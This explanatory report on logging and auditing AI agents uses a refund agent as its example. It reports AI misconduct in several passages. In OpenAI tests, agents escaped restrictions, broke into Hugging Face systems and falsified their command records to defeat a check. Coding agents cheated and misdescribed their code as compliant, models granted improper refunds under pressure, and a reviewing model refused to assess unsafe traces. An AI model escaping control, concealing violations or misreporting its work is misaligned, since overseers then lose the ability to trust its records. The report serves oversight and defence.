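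FINOS considers tiers 0 and 1 inadequate for high-risk systems under Article 12. This is clearly right for tier 0 but more debatable for tier 1, because the article requires logs of relevant events and does not mention reasoning. FINOS also asks organisations at every tier to write down their risk analysis and chosen tier, which takes an afternoon and gives the retailer something to show a regulator.

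### Redaction, encryption and hashes

Redaction removes sensitive details before the recorder stores an entry. If a customer types a full card number into the chat, software can replace all but the last four digits, which an auditor needs to check that a refund went to the right card. Because the log never holds the removed details, nobody can steal them from it or restore them later. The software will miss some personal details in free text, such as a mention of an illness, because they don't follow a pattern as card numbers do.

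Encryption keeps the details but limits who can read them. The retailer could encrypt the customer's message and photo and give the key to a team that does not run the agent. The amount, dates and rule version can stay readable so that software can still check whether the agent followed the rules. The main difficulty is managing the keys, because the evidence becomes unreadable if a key is lost, and anyone who steals a key may be able to read it. Encrypted messages are also harder to search, which makes it slower to find a fault that affected hundreds of customers.

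If the retailer encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, it can make one person's data unreadable by destroying that person's key. This technique is called crypto-shredding. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes its own logging framework, presents it as a way to delete data in line with data protection law. Crypto-shredding suits a hash chain because the stored entries do not change. It works only if the retailer also destroys every backup of the key and holds no readable copy of the data elsewhere.

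Storing only a hash goes further. Suppose the log contains nothing about the jug refund except the hash of this line:

order 77104, £18.00, card 4417, 4 March 2026

In August the customer insists that she received £8. The payment provider still has the details, so an auditor writes them out in the same form, computes the hash and compares it with the logged one. A match shows that the logged amount was £18.00, the same as the provider's. If the provider's entry were £8.00, the hashes would differ. The form must be identical, because even writing "£18" instead of "£18.00" would change the hash.

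If the provider has deleted its entry and nobody else kept the details, the hash can't be used to recover them.

A plain hash doesn't keep short details private, because someone can guess them by hashing every possibility. A refund of up to £20 has 2,000 possible amounts, and the last four digits of a card number have 10,000 possible values. If the order and date are known, that leaves 20 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a minute. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the line before hashing it. It then has to store that number with the original details, away from the log. Without the number, no one can confirm that a copy of the details is correct.

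### Separate views for different readers

Access limits reduce the danger without deleting anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that one record rarely suits every reader, since a full trace can expose sensitive data and a summary can omit what somebody needs to challenge a decision. It recommends separate views that all refer to the same action number and source record. For the jug refund, they might look like this:

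| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Customer | The amount, date and card, the reason for any deduction, and how to challenge the decision |
| Service staff | The conversation and photo, while the case is open |
| Manager | Daily totals, refusals and reversals, without names |
| Developer | Tool calls, errors and software versions, with personal details removed |
| Auditor | Amounts, dates, rules, permissions and approvals; the conversation and photo for sampled cases |

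The agent needs even less, because it can check its limit with the total already refunded on the order.

FINOS recommends strict access controls and a separation of duties. For the retailer, this means that whoever edits the refund rules should not also control who reads the log or when entries expire. The retailer should also record who opens the conversations and photos. That creates another log with its own retention period, but a short list of names and times is much less sensitive than the conversations and photos themselves.

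Customers are the readers designers are most likely to forget. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have complaint procedures they don't describe publicly. Still, a customer can't easily dispute a decision she can't identify. The retailer can help by putting the record number and a specific reason in every message about a refund or refusal.

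### A retention schedule for refunds

To choose how long to keep its records, the retailer needs to know how large they are and when complaints arrive. Suppose that the core fields take 2 kilobytes per decision, that the conversation and any explanation take another 8, and that 200 customers a day send a 2-megabyte photo. The 3.65 million decisions in a year then produce about 183 gigabytes. At £0.02 a gigabyte per month, keeping everything for six years would cost about £22 a month by the end. The reason to delete records is therefore what they contain rather than the price of storing them.

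Suppose the retailer receives 30 complaints a day about refunds, or 10,950 a year. If 80% arrive within 30 days of the logged action, 18% between then and six months, and 2% later, keeping records for 30 days would leave 2,190 complaints a year without a record. Keeping them for six months would leave 219. The retailer should replace these assumed percentages with figures from its own complaint files, including how long each complaint takes to resolve.

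The different parts of a record do not need the same period:

| Part of the record | Volume per year | Keep for | Amount held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, where the agent paid in full | 20.4 GB | 2 months | 3.4 GB |
| Conversation and explanation, other cases | 8.8 GB | 6 months | 4.4 GB |
| Photos | 146 GB | 6 months | 73 GB |
| Core fields, all decisions | 7.3 GB | 6 years | 43.8 GB |

The first retention period to shorten is the one for conversations that led to a full refund. Those customers got what they asked for, no refund rule depends on the text, and the payment provider has its own record of the payment. Keeping these conversations for two months still leaves time for a monthly audit and a month to follow up on its findings. Records of refusals need to be kept longer because no outside ledger contains them and refused customers are more likely to complain. The retention period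 for photos is the next to shorten, although once they are deleted an auditor can no longer judge whether an item was broken.

The retailer should delete the core fields last, since an auditor can use them to check the limit, window, card and retry rules. Six years matches the usual time limit for contract claims in England, but it is a long time to hold personal data over small sums. Paying all 219 late complaints without investigating them would cost at most £4,380 a year at £20 each, assuming word of the payments did not spread. A better reason to keep records for longer is to investigate faults that affect many people and take time to notice, such as a tendency to refuse one group of customers more often. If the retailer doesn't expect to look for such faults in old records, two years would be easier to defend.

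Two kinds of material need exceptions. The retailer must keep each version of its refund rules and each deployment's details for as long as any record refers to them, because a record marked "allowed under version 3" is of little use once version 3 has been deleted. When somebody complains, staff must be able to suspend deletion of the records for that case, both in the retailer's log and at the supplier that checked the photo.

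### Logs that expire before anyone asks

A written retention schedule does not guarantee that the records exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigating staff who used AI tools without their employer's approval. Many times, she asked a company for logs and it reported three days later that it could not find them or had never stored them. Some companies wrongly believed they were logging certain events. The firewall's record of connections to AI services is usually the first evidence to disappear, and it is often the clearest sign of what data left the company and when.

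Wityak sees companies only after something has gone wrong, so these gaps may be less common than her experience suggests. But the delays she describes are plausible. Services Australia received notice of the intrusion by an OpenAI agent 84 days after it happened. If its logs had been kept for only 30 days, the records of the intrusion would have been deleted nearly eight weeks before the notice arrived.

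Some logs delete their oldest entries when they reach a size limit. They cover fewer days when a fault increases the volume, which is when an operator most needs them. The retailer's core fields and conversations take up about 100 megabytes a day, so a 10-gigabyte log holds 100 days. If a fault makes the agent retry its refunds and triples the volume, new entries overwrite old ones after 33 days. The retailer can set an alert for when the oldest entry is younger than the retention schedule requires. Once a quarter, it can also ask staff to produce a complete record of a refusal from five months earlier, including the supplier's part.

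## Auditing the records afterwards

The refund agent produces about 300,000 records a month. At two minutes each, people would need 10,000 hours to read them all, so software has to check most of the log and people can read only a sample. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists auditing after the event as one of three ways to oversee agents, alongside real-time monitoring and steering. Refunds of up to £20 run without prior validation, so the audit is the main check on them.

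An audit of the refund log could follow these steps:

1. Confirm that nobody has altered the log and that no records are missing.
2. Run every rule that a program can decide on every record.
3. Draw a random sample of records for people to read.
4. Add cases that look suspicious.
5. Reconstruct each fault, including its cause and the other customers it affected.
6. Move kinds of action to a higher or lower risk tier if the results justify it.

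The auditor should first check that the log has not been altered, because checking an altered log for rule violations proves little. The auditor should also keep the random sample separate from the suspicious cases, since only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose of a log analysis before starting it. The purpose affects which mistakes matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for programming agents that deleted a database. Such cases are rare, so people can easily check each one the search finds, and the search should above all avoid missing any. An auditor who wants to know how often the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim must also limit false alarms, because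 they would inflate the estimate.

### Checks on every record

Mih distinguishes between what software can derive from the records and what people have to define beforehand. Software can confirm that a reference in one record leads to the record it names. It can also work out the overall verdict on a case, once someone has listed the records the case requires and given a rule for combining their results. People have to define when two records concern the same person, what each party's terms mean, and which verdict follows when a required record is missing.

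Suppose the supplier's damage check refers to customer C-310 and the retailer's record refers to account 55120. A program can't tell that these are the same person without a rule for matching them. The retailer also has to specify which of the supplier's results count as "damaged". If the supplier later adds a new result, such as "unclear", Mih's method keeps the record but does not treat that result as evidence of damage.

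A computer can check a month of refunds against the limit, window, card and retry rules in minutes. The auditor should investigate records that can't be checked against a rule as well as violations, because a missing field may mean the recorder has been dropping it for weeks.

The checking program can be wrong too, so Mih requires tests with defective records as well as sound ones. For example, the retailer could copy the records of a £25 refund that passes because a manager approved it, delete the approval from the copy, and run the check again. If the copy still passes, the program is not checking for approval. Some defects, such as an unreadable amount, should make the program report the defect and give no verdict. Tests that look only for wrong verdicts would miss a program that never reports such defects. Mih's draft leaves the format for listing required records to a later revision,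 so an operator can adopt these tests now but not the complete method.

None of the retailer's four rules would detect a wrongful refusal. They restrict what the agent may pay, so an agent that refused every claim would comply with all of them. The retailer would need human reviewers or a new rule to find wrongful refusals.

### The size of a random sample

Let p be the share of records with a fault and d the reviewer's catch rate. One randomly chosen record reveals a fault with probability p × d, so the chance of finding nothing in n records is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that figure has to be 5% or less, which gives

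n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Fault rate | Catch rate | Records to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 20 hours |
| 0.5% | 60% | 998 | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The size of the log has very little effect on how many records need to be reviewed. With a 1% fault rate and a perfect reviewer, the sample is about 294 records for a day of 10,000 decisions and 298 for a month of 300,000. A shop with a tenth of the retailer's business would have to review almost as many.

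If reviewers who catch every fault find none in 299 records, a fault rate of 1% or more is unlikely, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no faults at most one time in 20. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a day. If the reviewers catch only half of all faults, finding none in 299 records is evidence only against rates above about 2%.

A sample with no errors is also weak evidence against a short-lived fault. If the agent misreads the policy for one morning and wrongly refuses 300 customers, those cases make up 0.1% of the month's records, and a sample of 299 would miss all of them 74% of the time. Small groups of customers or products are similarly hard to check, since a product line with 2% of the decisions would contribute about six records. The retailer can draw a separate sample from any group it is worried about, and refusals are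 the obvious group to start with.

Spreading the reading over the month helps reviewers find faults sooner. Suppose they read 20 records a day, which takes 40 minutes, and catch 60% of faults. If a misread policy makes a further 2.5% of decisions wrong, they have a 26% chance each day of catching at least one of those errors, and a chance of just over 95% of having caught one by the end of the tenth day. If they instead read 600 records at the end of the month, they would very probably find the same fault, but on average about two weeks after it began. At £20 a refund, the fault costs £5,000 a day until it is found.

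### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

All of these numbers depend on the catch rate, which an auditor can measure by planting faults. Staff copy some real records, change one thing in each, and mix the copies into the reviewers' sample. They might replace the photo of a broken jug with one of an intact jug. The reviewers know that some records contain planted faults but not which ones. The altered copies must never go into the log.

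If the reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults, the measured catch rate is 60%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. If they find six of ten, the range is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use. The auditor can use the catch rate to correct the results of the real audit. If the reviewers found three genuine faults in a sample of 600 records, and their catch rate is 60%, the estimated total is about five, or 0.8% of the sample.

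Anthropic used the same technique when it swapped a dangerous command into its testers' permission prompts, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Auditors with that catch rate would have to read about 2,200 records, which would take about 73 hours, for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of decisions. An auditor reading a closed case without time pressure ought to do better than a programmer interrupted mid-task, but the retailer should measure its auditors' catch rate before relying on that assumption.

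Planted faults measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. If most of the planted faults are obvious, such as a refund for the wrong product, the catch rate will look too high. The best source of realistic faults is the retailer's own file of past mistakes.

### Why good outcomes can mislead

The retailer could save a lot of reading by checking only outcomes, such as complaints, reversals and daily totals. Kirgis and colleagues argue against this approach for tests of AI agents, where people usually report only whether the agent passed. They examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's policy. They used its strictest common score, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts.

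Researchers used logs from 13 models to find errors in 25 of the test's 50 tasks. Some expected answers broke the airline's policy, for example, and some database entries contradicted each other. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers searched mainly tasks that agents had failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. Even so, anyone who saw only the original scores would have blamed the agents for many failures that the test had caused.

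In 13 tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both older models, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A retailer would have trouble seeing this in its outcomes, because a customer who talks the agent into an £18 refund is satisfied and won't complain, and the payment stays within the limit.

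Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that outcomes are what count in the real world by arguing that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave later, so it matters how the agent reached its result. That argument is less relevant to a live refund, which isn't meant to predict anything. The retailer has a different reason to read the logs, because it can't otherwise tell whether the refund was right. It knows only whether it paid and whether the customer complained.

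Reviewers should compare the agent's account of a case with its tool calls, because the account may leave out the fault. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on coding tasks. The agents nearly always recognised in their reasoning that the task contained a conflict, but they explained it clearly in only 30% of cases. In more than a fifth, they described code that broke the specification as compliant.

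### Finding suspicious cases

A few searches will find records worth reading closely, such as payments that follow a refusal on the same order, repeated claims from one customer, refunds that staff later reversed, and decisions made in the first hours after a change to the model or the policy.

Persuasion is harder to search for because it happens in conversation, but a model can help find it. The instructions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their model could be adapted to refunds. The model would first find the policy that applies, then check whether the customer asked for something the policy forbids and pressed for an exception. It would flag the case only if the agent then broke the policy to satisfy that request, so it would not flag a different kind of error, such as paying the wrong customer by accident.

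Models also raise many false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues manually checked 50 test tasks for faults and compared their findings with those of two models. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged nine. Newer models may do better. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks, as a separate check by a team at Amazon matched the manual one on only 41 of the 50.

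False alarms matter more for refunds because faults are much rarer. Half of the test tasks were faulty, compared with perhaps 0.5% of refund decisions. On a day with 10,000 decisions, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates would flag 48 of the 50 wrong ones and nearly 3,600 correct ones. Even a model that flagged only 1% of correct decisions would raise about 100 false alarms a day, which would take more than three hours to read.

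Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion from an economic model of regulators. When people must review whatever the monitoring software flags but have little time, its false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Partial investment in AI monitoring can then create a backlog without deterring anyone.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a gate that decides which traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, need a full review by a model. In two simulated systems with several agents each, the gate cut the text that the model had to process by 82% and 86%. The audit still caught all ten attacks on each system and raised no false alarms on ten harmless runs. Ten attacks is a small sample, though, and an audit that misses a quarter of attacks would catch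 ten in a row about one time in 18.

The reviewing model also refused to assess 14 unsafe runs and one safe run in the study's experiments. Safety training can apparently stop a model from reading the traces that most need attention. An operator should send every refusal to a person rather than count it as a clean result.

### Anthropic's audit of flagged sessions

When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, it published the results of an audit of real session logs from May and June 2026. Its safety software had already flagged these sessions for review. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

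Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic reports a gap at every level of severity it tested. Grading whether the user requested the harm on a second scale is useful because some users do want to delete a database. A retailer could grade how much a wrong refund cost and, separately, whether a policy or a manager had authorised it.

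The two percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. Anthropic does not report how often its software flags each kind of session. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 300 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 8 of every 100,000 automatic ones, reversing the ranking.

Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The audit included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the announcement doesn't describe any human check of the model's grades. The audit is therefore moderate evidence that automatic approval did no worse than manual approval in the sessions it covered. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence on the comparison because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

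### Reconstructing a fault

Suppose a reviewer finds that on 12 May the agent refused a claim because the item had arrived 20 days earlier, although the policy allows 30. To check whether the error is isolated, the auditor searches the log for every claim the agent refused as late when 30 days or fewer had passed since delivery. The search returns 1,140 refusals. The earliest came on 8 May, eleven minutes after deployment 34 went live.

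Because of the timing, the new deployment is the most likely cause. To test this, the auditor can run a few hundred of the refused claims through both the old and new deployments, with the payment tool disconnected. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests replays of this kind, with one condition changed, as part of an audit. As Mih points out, nobody can reproduce a model's output simply by running the model again, so one replay can't establish what happened in a particular case. But if the old deployment refuses 2% of the claims and the new one refuses 60%, it's fairly clear that the new deployment is the cause.

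The 1,140 records also identify the customers the retailer has to pay. The retailer should then make the search a permanent rule, so that software flags any request refused as late if it was made within 30 days of delivery. In Mih's terms, the retailer has defined a judgement that previously only a person could make, so a program can now apply it to every record.

Larger incidents are much harder to reconstruct. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on an unsanctioned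 message board.

METR spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, on using AI to read this material. During the work, OpenAI had to raise METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Hall and Thompson ask how the investigators could know that their AI was telling the truth about the other agents. People could partly address this by checking a random sample of the AI's findings against the transcripts. By the same arithmetic, 299 correct findings in a row would be good evidence that fewer than 1% were wrong, but this check would not detect events that the AI had failed to report.

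Reconstruction can also come very late. Services Australia received notice of the OpenAI agent's intrusion only after 84 days, during which month-end audits would have given three chances to find it. The total alone doesn't show how long OpenAI took to find the intrusion and how long it then took to give notice. The retailer should record both delays for each of its own faults, since more frequent sampling shortens only the time taken to find them.

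Some faults arise between organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system. The retailer's auditor can look up any of the retailer's records but has to request the supplier's. The auditor should send that request as soon as a fault appears, before the supplier deletes anything.

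### Recovering what happened without a log

Sometimes the records an auditor needs don't exist. If the recorder failed for a day and the agent kept paying refunds, the payment provider's ledger would still have the amounts, cards and times, and the order system would have the delivery dates and the cards customers originally used. From these, the auditor could check the window and card rules for every payment. The auditor could also easily check the limit rule for orders with total refunds of £20 or less, but for larger totals would have to find evidence of approval elsewhere, perhaps in a manager's emails. The auditor couldn't check the retry rule, because no other system records refused attempts.

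Wrongful refusals would be the hardest faults to trace. The retailer could search the chat system, if that system keeps its own copy of conversations, or write to everyone who contacted the agent that day and invite them to claim again. Inviting new claims would lead to some undeserved refunds, but these would probably cost less than an investigation.

Asking the agent what it did would not make up for the missing records, since it may not remember the case and can still give a plausible account. If only text survives, the hidden word patterns that Nian and colleagues tested may indicate which agent wrote it. Without the agents' identifiers, the method was right less than a quarter of the time, so it could help an investigator decide where to look but would not support a conclusion about a particular refund.

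### When audits deter misconduct

An audit can do more than find faults if the agent's behaviour depends on the prospect of one. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this in an economics working paper that came out in October. They start from a standard result about crime, which is that a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In simplified form, let q be the chance of an audit, e the chance that the audit finds evidence of the violation, S the penalty and G the gain. The agent complies when

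q × e × S > G

Audits can be rare if the penalty is large enough. Penalties for people are limited because nobody can pay more than they own. A company that trains an AI agent sets the penalties in its training objective, so it can make them larger. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn beforehand which actions the auditor will check.

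More auditing can also lead to more concealment. Suppose two agents would gain 20 and 30 points from breaking a rule, and the penalty for being caught is 2,500 points. Either agent can give up 10 points to hide the violation, which halves the chance that an audit finds it. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Gain from the violation | Audit rate | Net result if open | Net result if hidden | What the agent does |
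|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 7.5 | 3.75 | Breaks the rule openly |
| 20 | 1% | −5 | −2.5 | Complies |
| 30 | 0.5% | 17.5 | 13.75 | Breaks the rule openly |
| 30 | 1% | 5 | 7.5 | Breaks the rule and hides it |

Doubling the audit rate deters the agent with less to gain, but the other agent starts hiding its violations. The auditor's chance of catching it stays at 0.5%, because audits are twice as frequent but half as effective. An audit rate of 2% would deter this agent too. But if 10 points were enough to erase the evidence completely, the agent would gain a net 20 points regardless of the audit rate or the penalty.

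In that situation, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or reducing the gain from a violation. An agent that earns credit only for completing a task has a reason to break the rules when it can't complete the task honestly. Giving it credit for stopping weakens that reason. For example, a refund agent could score as highly for handing a doubtful case to a person as for closing it.

They apply the model to the Hugging Face intrusion. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but expected a check on how they had done so. They kept attacking other systems to learn how to defeat that check, and some developed ways to falsify the record of their commands. OpenAI's grader didn't check how the answers were obtained, so the prospect of oversight encouraged concealment with no chance of detecting it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*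 (2026), which models the same incident, adds that deterrence would fade as agents watched others attack for days without consequences. This argument is informal, because the agents in the paper's formal model don't learn.

Market Business News notes that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. Some experimental evidence suggests that very rare audits may work poorly in practice. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained language models under different combinations of audit rate and fine, keeping the expected fine the same. Checking 2% of outputs with a fine of 50 gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely better than the 66.6% with no audits, though it halved an index of how far the model exploited its reward. Frequent audits with small fines did better, partly because a few very large fines make training unstable.

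The same study found that random audits improved the win rate about as much per audit as audits of suspicious outputs. Under the targeted audits, outputs also began to cluster just below the threshold that triggered a check. The excess was 3.7% (plausible range 0.1% to 7.5%), so it may be very small. A retailer that always reviewed refunds above £15 should still look for an unusual number of £14.99 refunds, though customers could cause this pattern as easily as the agent.

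Telling agents about an audit may change what they write more than what they do. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents told that a human auditor reviewed their chat posted twice as much about their own tasks. Most of these posts reported a faulty test, as if the auditor could fix it. The agents also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory.

These findings matter mainly to companies that train models. A retailer that buys its model can't write penalties into the training objective, so its audits probably deter the agent very little. The retailer should still choose each day's sample only after that day's log has closed, because its staff and customers may change their behaviour if they can predict which cases the auditor will read.

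### Changing the tiers

The audit gives the retailer a better estimate of p for each kind of refund, which may justify changing its tier. Checking £20 refunds saves money if more than about 2.2% of them are wrong, assuming that each check costs £0.20, reviewers catch 60% of wrong refunds, and they wrongly stop 6% of sound ones at a loss of £1 each. To be reasonably confident that a category is below that level, reviewers who catch 60% of faults would have to read 226 of its records and find none, which would take seven and a half hours.

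Suppose auditors find 12 faults in 300 glassware refunds. Correcting for the catch rate gives an estimated 20 faults, or about 6.7% of refunds. Checking each refund beforehand would then prevent about £0.80 in wrong payments per refund and cost about £0.26, including the cost of valid refunds that reviewers wrongly stop. The net saving would be about £0.54 per refund, so glassware should move to a higher tier until someone fixes the cause.

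The retailer shouldn't wait for that much evidence before acting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes stronger measures as confidence grows, from closer scrutiny after a weak signal to sanctions after a well-supported finding. The retailer might sample more refunds from the same category after one odd case, lower the daily cap after several confirmed faults, and stop payments after a clear misreading of the policy.

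Moving a category down to the log-only tier should require a clean sample from the current deployment. If the supplier updates the model the following week, the 226 records describe an agent the retailer no longer uses, and the reviewers have to start again.

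## Detecting changes to records after they are written

An audit begins by confirming that nobody has altered the log, and several people may have a reason to alter it. A developer may want to hide a mistake, an intruder to cover up a break-in, or a manager to win a dispute with a customer. Suppose the agent paid a £24 refund without approval, which broke its £20 limit. Somebody who wanted to conceal this could make five kinds of change:

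- edit the entry, so that the amount is £14
- reorder the entries, so that an approval from after the payment seems to come before it
- delete the entry from the middle of the log
- remove the latest entries, if the refund is recent
- rewrite the whole log, so that every entry fits the false version

The retailer can't rule these changes out, because somebody has to administer the storage, but it can make them detectable.

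### Logs without protection

Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, and report that most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. In one of their tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent was able to tamper with its log on three of the four assistants. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts, so it may not work every time. These assistants also have much wider access to the machine than a refund agent needs. Even so, the retailer should keep its log somewhere the agent can't write.

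The simplest defence is append-only storage. Linux can mark a file so that programs may add lines to it but not change or delete existing ones, and some cloud services can lock stored files for a fixed period. If only the recorder has permission to add entries, this prevents the agent and most staff from making any of the five changes. But an administrator can lift the Linux restriction, edit the £24 refund and restore the restriction without leaving any trace in the file.

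### A chain of four refunds

A hash chain can reveal such an edit, because each entry's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler one. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the refund in pounds and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

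| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £18 | 37 × 0 + 18 = 18 | 018 |
| 2 | £24 | 37 × 18 + 24 = 690 | 690 |
| 3 | £8 | 37 × 690 + 8 = 25,538 | 538 |
| 4 | £20 | 37 × 538 + 20 = 19,926 | 926 |

If somebody changes the second refund to £14, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 680, but the log still has 690. The editor could replace 690 with 680, but then the third hash should be 168 and the log has 538, so each repair moves the mismatch to the next record.

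An auditor can detect a deletion from the middle of the chain in the same way. If record 2 is missing, the auditor calculates the hash of the £8 refund from 018 and gets 674, not 538. Swapping records 2 and 3 also produces a mismatch.

However, an editor with access to the whole file can recalculate every hash after making the edit. The hashes become 018, 680, 168 and 236, a consistent chain with a £14 refund in it. A computer can do this for 10,000 records in about a second. Removing the last entry is even easier, because 018, 690 and 538 already form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening the genetic sequences that AI agents propose, notes that the beginning of any valid chain is also a valid chain. Without outside information, an auditor can't tell whether a log had its ending removed or was always that short.

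The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so an editor could change two refunds in a way that leaves the last hash at 926. Nobody has found two different inputs that produce the same hash with SHA-256, a real hash function.

### Signatures and keys that change

The recorder can also sign each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An editor without the secret key can still calculate the hashes 680, 168 and 236 but can't sign them. Signatures therefore expose edits and complete rewrites by anyone without the key. They don't expose records deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining records still have their original signatures. They also don't protect against whoever holds the key, usually the operator.

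An intruder who takes over the recorder also gets the key. In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed limiting the damage by regularly replacing the key and erasing the old one. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and stops an attacker who captures a machine from reading the entries it had already logged, or from changing or destroying them without detection.

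A simple scheme with changing keys works as follows:

1. The recorder and a trusted outsider start with the same key, K1.
2. The recorder uses K1 to compute a tag for record 1, a code that nobody can produce without K1.
3. It computes K2 from K1 with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and then erases K1.
4. It tags record 2 with K2, computes K3, erases K2, and so on.

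An intruder who takes over after record 4 finds only K5. The intruder would need K2 to change the second refund to £14, and can't practically work it out from K5. The outsider can derive every key from K1 and check all the tags.

The intruder can delete record 4 but can't tag a replacement, because K4 no longer exists. The log then either stops at record 3, while the agent is plainly still paying refunds, or continues with a record tagged with K5, which leaves a gap. From record 5 onwards, the intruder can write anything and give it a valid tag. The recorder should also tag each entry before queueing it, since an intruder could otherwise alter entries still in the queue.

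This scheme suits an honest operator that fears a break-in. It doesn't help a customer who distrusts the retailer, because a retailer that secretly kept K1 could forge every tag.

### A witness that stores two numbers

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the log's length and latest hash at intervals. For the four refunds, it would store "4 records, 926". If the retailer later changes £24 to £14 and recalculates the whole chain, the hashes will still match the records, but the fourth hash will be 236 instead of the 926 that the witness stored, so the auditor will know that somebody has changed the log.

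If the retailer removes record 4 instead, the log has three records, but the witness counted four. If a new £12 refund is then recorded in its place, the count is four again, but the hash is 918.

The log will usually have grown by the time an auditor checks it, so the auditor uses the witness's count to find which hash to compare. Entries the witness stored earlier help to locate a change. If the witness had also stored "1 record, 018", that would still match, so the change must come after record 1. The mismatch doesn't show the original amount. To find that, the auditor needs a backup or the payment provider's ledger, which would still have £24.

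With hourly visits and 10,000 records a day, about 417 records accumulate between visits. Until the next visit, anyone with access can change them without creating a mismatch with what the witness holds. Visits after every 100 records would shorten this period to about 14 minutes on average. The retailer could also add a visit just before the nightly batch leaves at 23:00, which would fix the record of the day's decisions before any money goes out. The witness needs about 40 bytes per visit, or roughly a kilobyte a day with hourly visits, and none of it is customer data.

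The retailer could also keep two versions of the chain, showing its accountant one with the £24 refund and a regulator one with £14. Both versions would pass every internal check, and the accountant and regulator would discover the difference only by comparing hashes with each other or with a witness.

A dishonest witness could sign both versions of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving evidence of what agents did, therefore has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it. For small refunds, two witnesses with no common interest would probably be enough.

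### Proving that one refund is in the log

A customer may want proof that the record of her £18 refund is in the log that the witness saw. With a chain, she would have to recalculate every hash from her record to the latest one. If her record is in the middle of a day's 10,000, she would need the 5,000 later records, which contain other people's details. If the chain used only a 32-byte fingerprint of each record, she would still need 160 kilobytes of fingerprints.

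A hash tree gives a much shorter proof. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains the tree with four records. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, records 1 and 2 together and records 3 and 4 together. It then hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single top hash. Changing any record changes the top hash, so the witness stores that hash.

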